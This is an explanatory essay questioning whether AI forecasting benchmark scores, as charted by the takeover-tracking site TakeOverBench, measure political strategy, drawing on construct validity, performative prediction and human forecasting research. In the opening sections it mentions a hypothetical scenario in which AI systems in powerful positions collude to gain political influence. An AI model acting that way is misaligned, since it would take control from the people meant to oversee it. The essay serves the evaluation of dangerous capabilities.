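# Whether forecasting accuracy measures social modelling and political strategy in AI models

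## The inference from forecasting scores to political strategy

Forecasting benchmarks test AI models on events that have not happened yet. A model gives a probability that a government will fall, that a war will kill more people this month than last, or that a share price will rise. The organisers score the probability once the outcome is known. Some people argue that a model that predicts elections and wars well must understand how people and institutions behave, and that it could use that understanding to gain influence over them.

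One example is TakeOverBench, a website launched in January 2026 that tracks AI systems' progress towards abilities that might let them take control away from humans. Two campaigning organisations run it: PauseAI, which wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful models, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival. They took a list of nine dangerous capabilities from a 2023 research paper and matched public benchmarks to its items. For "political strategy", the site shows scores from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In one of the site's four takeover scenarios, AI systems in powerful positions collude. The site lists three abilities for this scenario: political strategy, long-horizon planning and situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances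 it is in.

TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* explains why the two organisations chose ForecastBench. They write that forecasting is a fundamental component of strategic planning. Games such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy, test some aspects of political strategy, they write, but nobody knows how well play in such games corresponds to real political decisions. Since few other tests exist, they consider ForecastBench the most suitable one available, but concede that it "does not directly measure political strategy".

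The scarcity of alternatives is a reason to use ForecastBench, but not a reason to believe that its scores track political strategy. The doubt about games applies to forecasting questions too, since predicting next month's interest rate also has an uncertain connection to running a campaign or holding a coalition together. The claim about components is stronger, because someone who cannot anticipate how others will react will plan badly. But a model could have that component of political strategy without the rest, and its forecasting score could come from a different component.

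TakeOverBench.com's home page warns that some scores may not perfectly reflect the capability beside them. Otto (2026), in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, told a reader that a score of 100% would not mean a takeover, because no one knows at what level of capability a takeover becomes possible. Despite these caveats, a chart that shows forecasting scores under the heading "political strategy" invites readers to infer strategic ability from forecasting accuracy, and that inference needs to be checked.

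### What political strategy includes

The list of nine capabilities comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which argues that developers should test models for abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale. The paper describes political strategy as the social modelling and planning an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence. This ability must extend beyond dealings with one or two people to "scenarios with multiple actors and rich social context".

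The definition has three parts. Social modelling means representing what people and institutions believe, want and are likely to do, including how they react to one another. Planning means using that model to choose a course of action. Acting means gaining influence and then using it, through bargains, promises, threats, appointments and votes. Forecasting bears most directly on social modelling, because the forecaster does not have to choose an action or persuade anyone involved in the events.

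However, Shevlane and colleagues themselves use forecasting as an illustration, writing that a model with this capability can score highly in forecasting competitions "on questions relating to global affairs or political negotiations". The inference has therefore been in the literature since the definition was written, and did not originate with a campaign website. But their example covers only questions about global affairs and negotiations, whereas ForecastBench also includes questions about swimming records and share prices. Their example also runs from the capability to the score, implying that a good political strategist would forecast well. TakeOverBench relies on the reverse inference, that a model which forecasts well is to that extent a good political strategist. People who understand politics well may predict it accurately, but so may people with a large archive and a sound grasp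 of statistics.

Shevlane and colleagues propose that worrying results on tests of dangerous capabilities should lead a developer to delay or pause a training run, or to hold back a release. A misleading test could therefore raise a false alarm about political manipulation when a model is only quick at finding statistics, or miss a real talent for assembling coalitions because the model had no access to the news on the day of the test.

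### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires every forecast to be submitted before anyone knows the answer. This prevents the answers from leaking into the text used to train the models being tested, as often happens with ordinary benchmarks.

ForecastBench holds a round every two weeks, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The system samples the questions ten days before forecasts are due, publishes them at the start of the due date, and gives teams 24 hours to submit. A new entry joins the ranking after 50 days, when enough questions have resolved to judge it.

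Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. (The 2024 version had 1,000, half of which asked about pairs of events.) Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and data series: conflict and protest counts from the database ACLED, economic figures from FRED, share prices from Yahoo! Finance, and records from Wikipedia. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from the round of 28 September 2025. One dataset question asked whether the Philippines would see more riots in a coming 30-day period than its average over the previous 360 days. One market question asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel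 between 2 June and 30 September 2025.

The information provided with a question matters, and it varies by question type. For a dataset question, the prompt includes the current value of the series and an explanation of it. For a market question, the prompt depends on the leaderboard. Models on the Baseline leaderboard, which doesn't allow tools or extra help, get only the question. On the Tournament leaderboard, where teams may use any method, the prompt also includes the crowd forecast, which is the market price or the combined forecast of the people on the platform.

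The scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a coalition government will fall by 1 June and a 20% chance that the central bank will raise its rate by the same date. The government falls, and the rate stays the same. The first forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 and the second scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, for an average of 0.20. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

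Squared probabilities mean little to most readers, so in March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute adopted a second scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

The square root of the 0.20 average is about 0.447, so the model in the example gets an index of about 55. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, one who is certain and right every time scores 100, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 0. When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the scale, superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) scored 70.6 and the best AI entries scored 67.9.

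The index can be mistaken for a percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side of 50% every time, but gets an index of 51. Under the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. Kučinskas and colleagues at first wrote that the index kept this property, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the claim after a reader objected. On a single question, the index falls in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely scores better on average by reporting 100%. Models still rank in the same order under both measures, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

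ForecastBench averages scores on the two kinds of question separately and gives the two averages equal weight. It also adjusts for difficulty, so success on easy questions earns less credit and models that answered different questions can be compared.

TakeOverBench uses another scale, on which 100% stands for the best forecaster in the data and 0% for the worst. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 led the site's political strategy chart with 23%. This score isn't comparable with one on the Brier Index, where 23 would be far worse than answering 50% to every question. GPT-5's entry was labelled "zero shot with crowd forecast", which means that the model saw the human crowd's forecast with the question, but no worked examples. The fourteen highest entries on the chart all had the crowd forecast. OpenAI's o3 scored 20% with it and 8% without it, but a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash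 scored 8% with it and 12% without it.

None of the scoring formulas takes into account how the forecaster arrived at the probability. A 40% forecast based on weighing the coalition partners' motives scores the same as a 40% forecast based on a table of how long such governments last.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this difficulty long before AI researchers did, because they can't observe a trait such as conscientiousness directly. They have to build a test and then show that it measures conscientiousness and not, say, the wish to make a good impression. They call this property construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models, defining a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its scores are evidence for claims about the ability in question.

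Two of the standard checks use correlations. Convergent validity requires that a score correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability. If forecasting scores measure social modelling, then models that forecast well should also tend to do well at negotiation and at games of alliance and betrayal. Discriminant validity requires that the score correlate less strongly with scores on tests of different abilities. This check is harder for language models to pass, because models that are better at one thing are often better at everything. If forecasting scores correlated strongly with negotiation scores, but just as strongly with algebra scores, the forecasting test would be measuring general ability, and its correlation with negotiation would not be specific evidence about political strategy.

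Bastani and colleagues, who developed ForecastBench, present forecasting accuracy as a proxy for general intelligence, saying that forecasting draws on data gathering, causal reasoning, probabilistic thinking and the synthesis of information. They do not offer forecasting accuracy as a measure of political skill, so criticism of TakeOverBench's label "political strategy" does not apply to their benchmark.

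Many benchmark papers omit checks of this kind. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, even under a lenient standard by which using realistic tasks could be enough. 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of similar abilities, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear.

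Bean and colleagues also warn about hidden subtasks. A test of commonsense reasoning, for example, may depend on whether the model knows certain facts, and the remedy is to measure that knowledge separately and adjust for it. They consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a sound test of school mathematics, but see a problem in treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. Similarly, ForecastBench may be an excellent test of forecasting, but inferring skill at political strategy from its scores requires separate evidence.

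### Two readings of a high score

The inference is more pressing now that AI systems have matched or nearly matched superforecasters on some tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this in July 2026.

On the social-modelling reading, forecasting accuracy shows that a model understands political actors. The model cannot have memorised the answers, because they did not exist when it made its forecasts. Many political questions depend on what particular people decide, such as whether a minister resigns, a rebel group accepts terms, or a senator breaks with her party. The argument is that a model that is repeatedly right about such decisions, across countries and institutions, must have some usable representation of who wants what and who can stop whom, and that a strategist needs the same representation.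 Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which introduces a rival benchmark, makes a more general form of the claim, calling forecasting a test of "information retrieval, world modeling, judgment under uncertainty".

That list also includes retrieval, which leaves the argument open to attack. On the rival reading, high scores come mostly from four things that require little insight into people. One is news, since the event may be half decided and widely reported by the time of the forecast. Another is the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. The other two are copying the crowd and calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibration helps because the Brier score penalizes overconfidence heavily.

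Two of the questions from September 2025 show how a forecaster could do well without modelling the politics involved. The question about riots in the Philippines gives a yearly average for comparison, and a forecaster could make a fairly good forecast from recent counts without knowing anything about Philippine politics. The question about India and Pakistan covered 2 June to 30 September, and forecasts were due on 28 September. With two days left out of four months, the number of casualties so far was more useful to a forecaster than an understanding of deterrence.

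There is direct evidence of copying. Bastani and colleagues found that when GPT-4.5 saw the crowd forecast, its own answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it, and it gave the market's exact number on 26 of 122 questions. They acknowledge that this reveals little about the model's abilities. The original scoring rules may even encourage copying. Some market questions stay open for years, and until one resolves, Karger and colleagues score a forecast by its distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, so agreeing with the crowd counts as accuracy.

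Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues for the rival reading at length, stressing how well data series with long histories and quick feedback suit language models. This position is unsurprising, since Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives much the same account, and its writer works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. He thinks AI forecasters are now close to skilled humans, but he rates their judgement as generally worse than people's and attributes their success mainly to speed and capacity. He says an AI agent can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and can ground nearly every part of a forecast in historical base rates. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. For another, it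 followed Vatican newsletters for word of the Pope's travel plans. Both are impressive examples of what a good research assistant does. However, this account is one practitioner's impression, and he also says the agents now reason through questions much as a skilled human would.

The coalition government from the earlier example shows why forecasting scores alone cannot establish that a model has done social modelling. One model gives a 40% chance of collapse by reasoning that the junior partner's leader faces a party congress in May and needs a quarrel. Another gives the same estimate after retrieving a newspaper column that makes the same point. A third uses the market price of 38%. When the government falls, the first two score 0.36 and the third about 0.38. Only the first has done any social modelling, but its score is the same as the second's and close to the third's.

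The two readings do, however, lead to different expectations about things other than the headline score.

| Where to look | If scores reflect a grasp of actors | If scores reflect news, base rates, calibration and copying |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Models keep a clear lead over simple methods where people's choices decide the outcome | Models do best on long data series and lose their lead where history is thin |
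| Simple statistical rules | Rules fall well short on political questions | Rules come close to the models |
| Parts of the score | Models separate events that will happen from those that will not, even with the same news as everyone else | Much of the gain comes from better-adjusted probabilities |
| News and crowd forecasts taken away | Accuracy drops but stays well above base rates | Accuracy drops to about the level of base rates |
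| Written reasons | Reasons about aims and constraints go with better forecasts | Accurate forecasts rest on past frequencies, recent reports and prices |
| Effects of an intervention | Skill carries over to questions about what would happen if someone acted | Skill falls away, because past frequencies and prices seldom cover the case |
| Other tests | Scores follow negotiation and strategy games more closely than mathematics | Scores follow general ability, or nothing in particular |
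| Training on forecasting questions | Negotiation and planning improve too | Only forecasting improves |

The rows are not equally strong evidence. A fall in accuracy without news would prove little by itself, since a seasoned diplomat would also do badly after a month without newspapers. A better test is whether the model forecasts more accurately than a simple rule given the same news. Written reasons are also weak evidence, because a model can take its number from a market and then write a fluent paragraph about a minister's motives. The row on interventions comes closest to testing strategy, since a strategist has to know the effects of actions nobody has taken yet. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, leaves open whether success on ordinary questions carries over to questions about interventions.

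These readings are compatible. A model might get most of its score from news and base rates and a small part from understanding how politicians behave. Someone worried about political influence would want to measure that small part, but a leaderboard position does not show how large it is. Researchers have to find out how much accuracy remains after accounting for news and base rates, and whether the remainder has anything to do with understanding people.

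## What accurate prediction requires and what strategy requires

The simplest argument for treating forecasting accuracy as a sign of strategic ability is that planning depends on anticipating reactions. This argument is limited but hard to dispute. A party leader who threatens to expel a rebel, for example, has to judge whether the rebel will back down or leave with ten colleagues.

A second argument concerns novel political events. Base rates help when a forecaster has many similar cases to count, but some political events have no close precedent, such as a party splitting over a question that did not exist five years ago. A forecaster who stays accurate over hundreds of such events should therefore have more than base rates, most likely a model of the people involved.

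In *Predicting human behaviour*, Stafford describes a related argument by the researcher Dokyun Lee. Physicists can use the same mechanics to predict the path of a ball kicked in New York and of a rocket fired from Kenya, because they know the principles that generate the data. A system that has only fitted a curve to past observations can recall them and fill in the gaps between them, but Lee argues that this doesn't show how well it will do on cases outside their range. He doubts that language models have a causal model of human behaviour, and expects them to fail in new situations. His argument can also support the proxy, because if only a causal model allows success in new situations, a language model that succeeds in them must have one.

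Sustained accuracy is evidence that a forecaster has a model of the actors only on questions it could not have answered from the pattern of earlier cases. Even a new event can fit such a pattern. A particular prime minister may never have faced a vote of no confidence before, but if most governments survive such votes, a forecaster can do well by predicting that this one will too. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, describes language models as pattern matchers and argues that matching may be good enough where a social phenomenon is widely discussed and documented. Her paper is mainly about models that stand in for survey respondents and experimental subjects, so it does not settle how models forecast elections, but elections are among the most widely discussed and documented social phenomena.

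### The bill and the two concessions

Even for a forecaster who understands the actors, predicting an outcome is a different task from choosing how to influence it. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of passing as it stands. A concession to faction A would raise the chance to 85%, while a concession to faction B would lower it to 55% because it would offend members who now support the bill. A leader who wants the bill to pass has time to negotiate with only one faction. Even if the 70% forecast is exactly right, she cannot work out from it which faction to approach.

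In a second hypothetical parliament, the effects are reversed, so conceding to B helps and conceding to A hurts. The correct forecast for the bill as it stands is still 70%, and its expected Brier score is 0.21 in both parliaments. A leader who tosses a coin to choose which faction to concede to passes the bill 70% of the time on average, while one who knows the effects passes it 85% of the time. Testing a model only on whether the bill will pass therefore can't show whether it can identify the concession that helps.

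A good forecaster also has to think about concessions, since the leader may well offer one. If the forecaster expects her to offer one and thinks A and B equally likely, the right forecast is the average of 85% and 55%, which is again 70%. But that average leaves out the difference between A and B, which the leader needs to know to choose between them.

Medical models that predict patient outcomes have the same problem. *From algorithms to action* points out that such a model estimates a patient's chances on the assumption that doctors will keep treating patients as they always have. The 70% likewise depends on the leader behaving as leaders in her position usually do, but she is deciding whether to behave differently.

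More data of the same kind may even mislead a leader deciding whether to make a concession. Suppose leaders make concessions only when a bill is in trouble. Troubled bills pass 35% of the time without a concession and 50% of the time with one, while safe bills pass 90% of the time. In the historical record, bills with concessions pass far less often than bills without them, so a forecaster who hears of a concession is right to lower the estimate. This is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome given that some other event is observed. The leader needs a causal forecast, the probability of the outcome if she brings that event about. Here, making a concession raises a troubled bill's chance of passing by 15 percentage points. *Everything Is Prediction* argues that no amount of predictive accuracy can provide a causal forecast without further assumptions about cause, which might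 come from the design of an experiment. Some of the best predictors are consequences of the event and can't be used to bring it about, such as a removal van outside the prime minister's residence when the government is falling.

Some decisions don't require causal knowledge of this kind. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first has to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs only a forecast. Politicians often make decisions of the second kind, such as when they befriend a candidate they expect to win, and a model that forecasts well would help them. However, *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* argues that this division is too clean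 because it leaves out the step from prediction to intervention. For example, a party whip with an accurate list of likely rebels knows whom to visit but still has to work out what to offer them.

### Goals, private information and influence

The bill example also makes the leader's task look easier than it is, because her goal and her two options are given. In a forecasting test, too, the organisers choose the event and the deadline. A strategist has to decide what she wants and think of possible moves, including ones nobody has suggested, such as delaying the vote until a hostile committee chair retires. The move that makes success most likely also may not be the best one. Suppose the bill is worth 100 to the leader intact, 80 after the concession to A, and 0 if it fails. Offering nothing then has an expected value of 0.70 × 100 = 70, while conceding has an expected value of 0.85 × 80 =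 68, so she should leave the bill unchanged.

Strategists also work with information that forecasters seldom have. The leader may know that two supposed opponents have privately promised her their votes, which would make the public forecast of 70% far too low. She has to judge whether the promises are sincere, use them without exposing who made them, and hide from faction A how badly she needs its support. Forecasting benchmarks mostly test what a model can do with public information, so good scores on them are weak evidence that it can extract a secret, keep one or bluff.

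The remaining difference is that a strategist tries to change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the events they are about. Its opening example is a bank that judges a borrower likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper evaluates a forecasting rule by its performative risk, which is the expected loss on the outcomes that follow from using that rule.

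Perdomo and colleagues work through the example of a biased coin whose bias shifts with the forecast, and the same mathematics applies to a bill whose chance of passing depends on the published forecast. Suppose the bill has a 70% chance if the published forecast is 50%, and every point above 50 attracts waverers and adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecaster who publishes 75% will be exactly right, because 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 75. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable because, given the outcomes it produces, the forecaster has no reason to change it. But a forecaster can get a better score by publishing about 83%, which raises the true chance to just under 77%. That forecast is too high, but its expected Brier score is 0.183, better than the 0.188 for the 75% forecast, because the outcome has become more certain.

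Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, since publishing a forecast could change people's behaviour and make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence outcomes and still be calibrated. Perdomo shows that algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently, but also that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In an extreme case, undecided legislators follow the published forecast so closely that a bill's chance of passing equals the forecast. Forecasts of 50% and 100% would then both be perfectly calibrated, but the first would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 and the second a score of 0.

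Perdomo also notes that one can replace the squared error with a loss that rewards a particular outcome, such as −outcome. Someone who minimises this loss wants the bill to pass, rather than to be right about whether it will. A single model's entry on ForecastBench is very unlikely to sway a parliament, so its score there reflects almost none of its ability to bring about an outcome. That could change if many people came to act on a model's forecasts, and a good score might then partly reflect the model's influence.

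That kind of accuracy can also accompany bad decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues this about medicine, and the same could happen in politics. If a party stops spending money in the seats its model expects it to lose, and then loses them, the model looks accurate, even though the party may have been able to win some of them by continuing to spend.

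### Prediction and explanation in social science

Social scientists have long disputed whether good prediction shows understanding, and they have reached a fairly clear answer about statistical models. Shmueli (2010) argues in *To Explain or to Predict?* that explanation and prediction call for different models. A theory links abstract things such as loyalty and fear, while the data contain only measurable stand-ins such as past votes. Explanation needs a formula that matches the causal theory, but prediction can use any formula that predicts well, and the causally correct one may not be the best.

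The reason lies in how prediction error breaks down. For a squared loss such as the Brier score,

expected error = irreducible noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Bias is the systematic error of a wrong model, and estimation variance is the error that comes from fitting a model to limited data. For a bill with a true 70% chance of passing, the noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose a political scientist has the right theory of coalition bargaining but only a dozen past votes to fit it to, and her model has no bias and an estimation variance of 0.03. Its expected error is 0.21 + 0.03 = 0.24. A crude base rate that contains no account of bargaining, with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.005, has a lower expected error of 0.21 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.225.

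Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns researchers against treating a model built for prediction as an explanation without considering these trade-offs. Several models may predict equally well but suggest conflicting explanations. However, he adds that very large neural networks often escape the trade-off between bias and variance, and accepts that they can represent the structure of a phenomenon internally, in a form too complex for people to interpret. Language models are such networks, so Shmueli's argument shows that an accurate language model may lack a model of political actors, but not that it must.

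Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, distinguish the feeling of having made sense of something from success in predicting it, both of which people call understanding. Neither implies the other. They cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70% of the time. Someone who always guessed that location would be right 70% of the time without knowing why the users go there. They also describe "peeking", in which researchers watch a post spread online for a while before predicting how far it will go. Peeking improves accuracy, but it changes the task from explaining success to detecting it early. Forecasters who answered the India and Pakistan question two days before its deadline had much the same advantage.

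The same three researchers still want social scientists to care more about prediction, and their reasons are the best reply to the sceptic. People can make sense of almost any event once it has happened, so a theorist who explains every election afterwards but never predicts one has given little reason to believe the explanations. Shmueli agrees that prediction is a "reality check" on theories and a straightforward way to compare rival ones. *Predictive Non-equilibrium Social Science* (2013) cites the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who held in 1948 that explanation without predictive power was "pre-scientific". Shmueli notes, however, that later philosophers rejected Hempel and Oppenheim's view that explaining and predicting are the same thing.

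For language models, this reply is strongest when forecasts are bad. If a model writes shrewd analyses of coalition politics but forecasts coalition votes no better than a base rate, that is a reason to distrust the analyses, unless the votes were close to unpredictable. Hofman and colleagues stress this exception because even a perfect forecaster does badly when luck largely decides outcomes.

*Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts, Athey and colleagues, 2021) classifies research by how much it estimates causal effects and how much it tests predictions of outcomes. Integrative modelling, the paper's term for work that does both, uses causal relationships to predict outcomes in unseen situations, including those that someone has deliberately changed. Ordinary forecasting predicts what will happen in situations like those already seen, but a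 strategist needs the integrative kind of prediction. An account of the paper from the University of Pennsylvania, where Watts directs a lab, describes integrative work as rare in social science, so there is little established practice for testing language models on it.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely correlated

People who call forecasting a proxy for political strategy could mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that nobody can be a good strategist without forecasting accurately, that anyone who forecasts accurately is a good strategist, or that the two tend to go together.

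If political strategy required accurate forecasting, a developer could treat a model's low forecasting score as reassuring. Strategy does require some prediction, because choosing between actions involves predicting their effects. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* notes that causal inference can be seen as a special kind of prediction, made under a supposition about what someone does. Most benchmarks test a different kind, however. A union leader may understand his own members very well and still be bad at forecasting exchange rates. Stronger evidence that strategy doesn't require accuracy would be people or models that gain influence often enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, while forecasting poorly even on the politics they know. Studies of human experts bear on this, and so would a model that negotiates well but has a low forecasting score.

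The bill example shows that accuracy on ordinary questions is not sufficient for strategy, since a forecaster can predict the vote exactly and have no idea which concession to offer. How often this happens with real models is still an open question. Comparisons with simple statistical rules help answer it, because these rules have no strategy, and if one matches a model's score, that score is not evidence of strategy. Experiments that score causal forecasts test more directly whether a model knows which actions would work, as do games in which it has to choose moves and win.

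The weakest claim is that forecasting accuracy and strategic skill are correlated across models, which is all TakeOverBench needs for a chart of progress. One brilliant forecaster who negotiates badly would not refute it. Testing it requires scores for many models on both forecasting and strategy, and a measure of general ability. Even a strong correlation might not hold for newer models. If a developer trained a model heavily on forecasting questions and its negotiating did not improve, a prediction based on earlier models would overestimate its political skill.

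## Studies of human forecasters and of predictions about conflicts

Researchers have tested people's political forecasts since the 1980s, long before they tested those of language models. If the most accurate forecasters were also the people who best understand allies and rivals, that would be some reason to think a model's forecasting score measures the same understanding.

### Experts, simple rules and styles of thinking

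The best-known study is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He asked them for probabilities on questions inside and outside their own fields, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, or whether war would break out on the Korean peninsula. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports 82,361 forecasts by 2003, while *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports about 28,000. The first figure is about three times the second, probably because it counts each of three possible answers separately.

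According to Gardner and Tetlock, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Tschoegl and Armstrong add that the experts barely outperformed well-informed people from outside the field, if at all. Gardner and Tetlock say that extra knowledge stops helping at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*.

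This is a problem for using forecasting accuracy as a measure of political understanding. A specialist in Chinese politics presumably knows more than a newspaper reader about who in Beijing wants what. Either that knowledge does little to improve forecasts, in which case a forecasting score mostly doesn't measure it, or specialists understand their subjects less well than they think.

In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) favours something like the latter explanation. He is a political scientist who builds forecasting models from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. He argues that experts train to accumulate facts, and that this training doesn't teach them to turn facts into predictions. He complains that Tetlock chose people for their knowledge of a country or region rather than their knowledge of negotiation, credible commitment and strategic interaction. If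 he is right, Tetlock's book shows that area specialists forecast poorly but leaves open how well strategists forecast.

Later work by Tetlock also suggests that expertise matters more on some topics than on others. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) re-examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997. It found that accuracy fell faster over long periods on topics where expertise had given no advantage in short-range forecasts.

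Tetlock found that the better forecasters among his experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information. He called the worse group hedgehogs and the better group foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one big idea everywhere and often called events certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many ideas and sources and were less sure of themselves. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better and sometimes beat the simple rules. However, Tetlock could lead foxes more easily than hedgehogs into giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

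In Tetlock's comparison of foxes and hedgehogs, foxes are distinguished by how they handle evidence. Their approach might help a party leader who has to revise her opinion of a rival, but a fox may be very bad at bargaining, and the comparison would not show it.

### What predicted accuracy in the Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. IARPA chose the 199 questions, on matters such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, outperformed the others two years in a row. The team gave its volunteers a set of tests before they began. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed 743 volunteers who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions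 each.

These volunteers did much better than chance. Their Brier scores averaged 0.30, whereas giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so on a yes-or-no question their scores are twice as large as ForecastBench's would be for the same forecast. After the first 25 questions had closed, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far. The gap between the two groups lasted for the rest of the two years, which suggests that accuracy in political forecasting is not all luck.

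The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Lower scores are better in the original, so the signs are reversed here to make positive correlations indicate better forecasts.

| Measure | What it captured | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief updating | Number of predictions made per question | 0.49 |
| Teamwork | Random assignment to a team of about 15 instead of working alone | 0.30 |
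| Deliberation | Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Pattern reasoning | Visual puzzles (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge | True-or-false tests of current affairs, one each year | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Probability training | Random assignment to a course on base rates and common biases | 0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 0.15 |
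| Open-mindedness | Questionnaire on weighing evidence against one's own view | 0.10 |
| Fox or hedgehog | One question on which animal the forecaster resembled | 0.09 |

Mellers and colleagues did not count the last of these as statistically significant, so the distinction between foxes and hedgehogs, which mattered a great deal in Tetlock's book, made little difference here. However, one self-rating is a crude measure of thinking style, and these volunteers rated themselves slightly more hedgehog-like on average.

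None of the tests measured a social or strategic skill, such as working out what another person is thinking, winning an argument, striking a bargain or spotting a bluff. The researchers assigned people to teams at random, so the 0.30 for teamwork shows that working in a team improved forecasts. It doesn't measure whether people who are good at working with others forecast better. Team members shared news articles, explained their reasoning and criticised one another's forecasts, which would help even a forecaster who is bad at judging what other people are thinking.

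Of the traits measured, political knowledge comes closest to social modelling. One test question was whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute, which a forecaster could answer from the news. But knowing how an institution works can also mean knowing what the people in it can do. Mellers and colleagues use the example of whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by September 2011. A forecaster who had read only that most members favoured recognition might expect it soon, while one who knew how permanent members of the Security Council can delay a vote would be more cautious. The second forecaster is doing a simple form of social modelling, which may account for some of the correlation of about 0.2 between political knowledge and accuracy.

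Accuracy correlated most strongly with belief updating, which fits the rival explanation better. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, and when they looked only at the last forecast, it grew. Frequent updaters were therefore more accurate partly because their later forecasts could take in later news. Probability training also raised accuracy, although it didn't cover politicians. Forecasters were taught to look for comparable cases, extrapolate trends, average several estimates and use statistical models where they existed.

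Skill at judging people could still have contributed to accuracy without being measured. All the significant measures together had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, which accounts for about 41% of the variance between forecasters (0.64² ≈ 0.41). Luck is unlikely to explain most of the rest, because scores were consistent across questions, with a reliability of 0.88. Some lasting difference between good and bad forecasters therefore went unmeasured. It could include skill at judging people, but also other things, such as knowing which newspapers to read.

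The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they scored as high as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the main test of cognitive reflection. Correlations usually shrink when everyone in a sample scores high, so the table probably understates how much reasoning ability matters among people in general.

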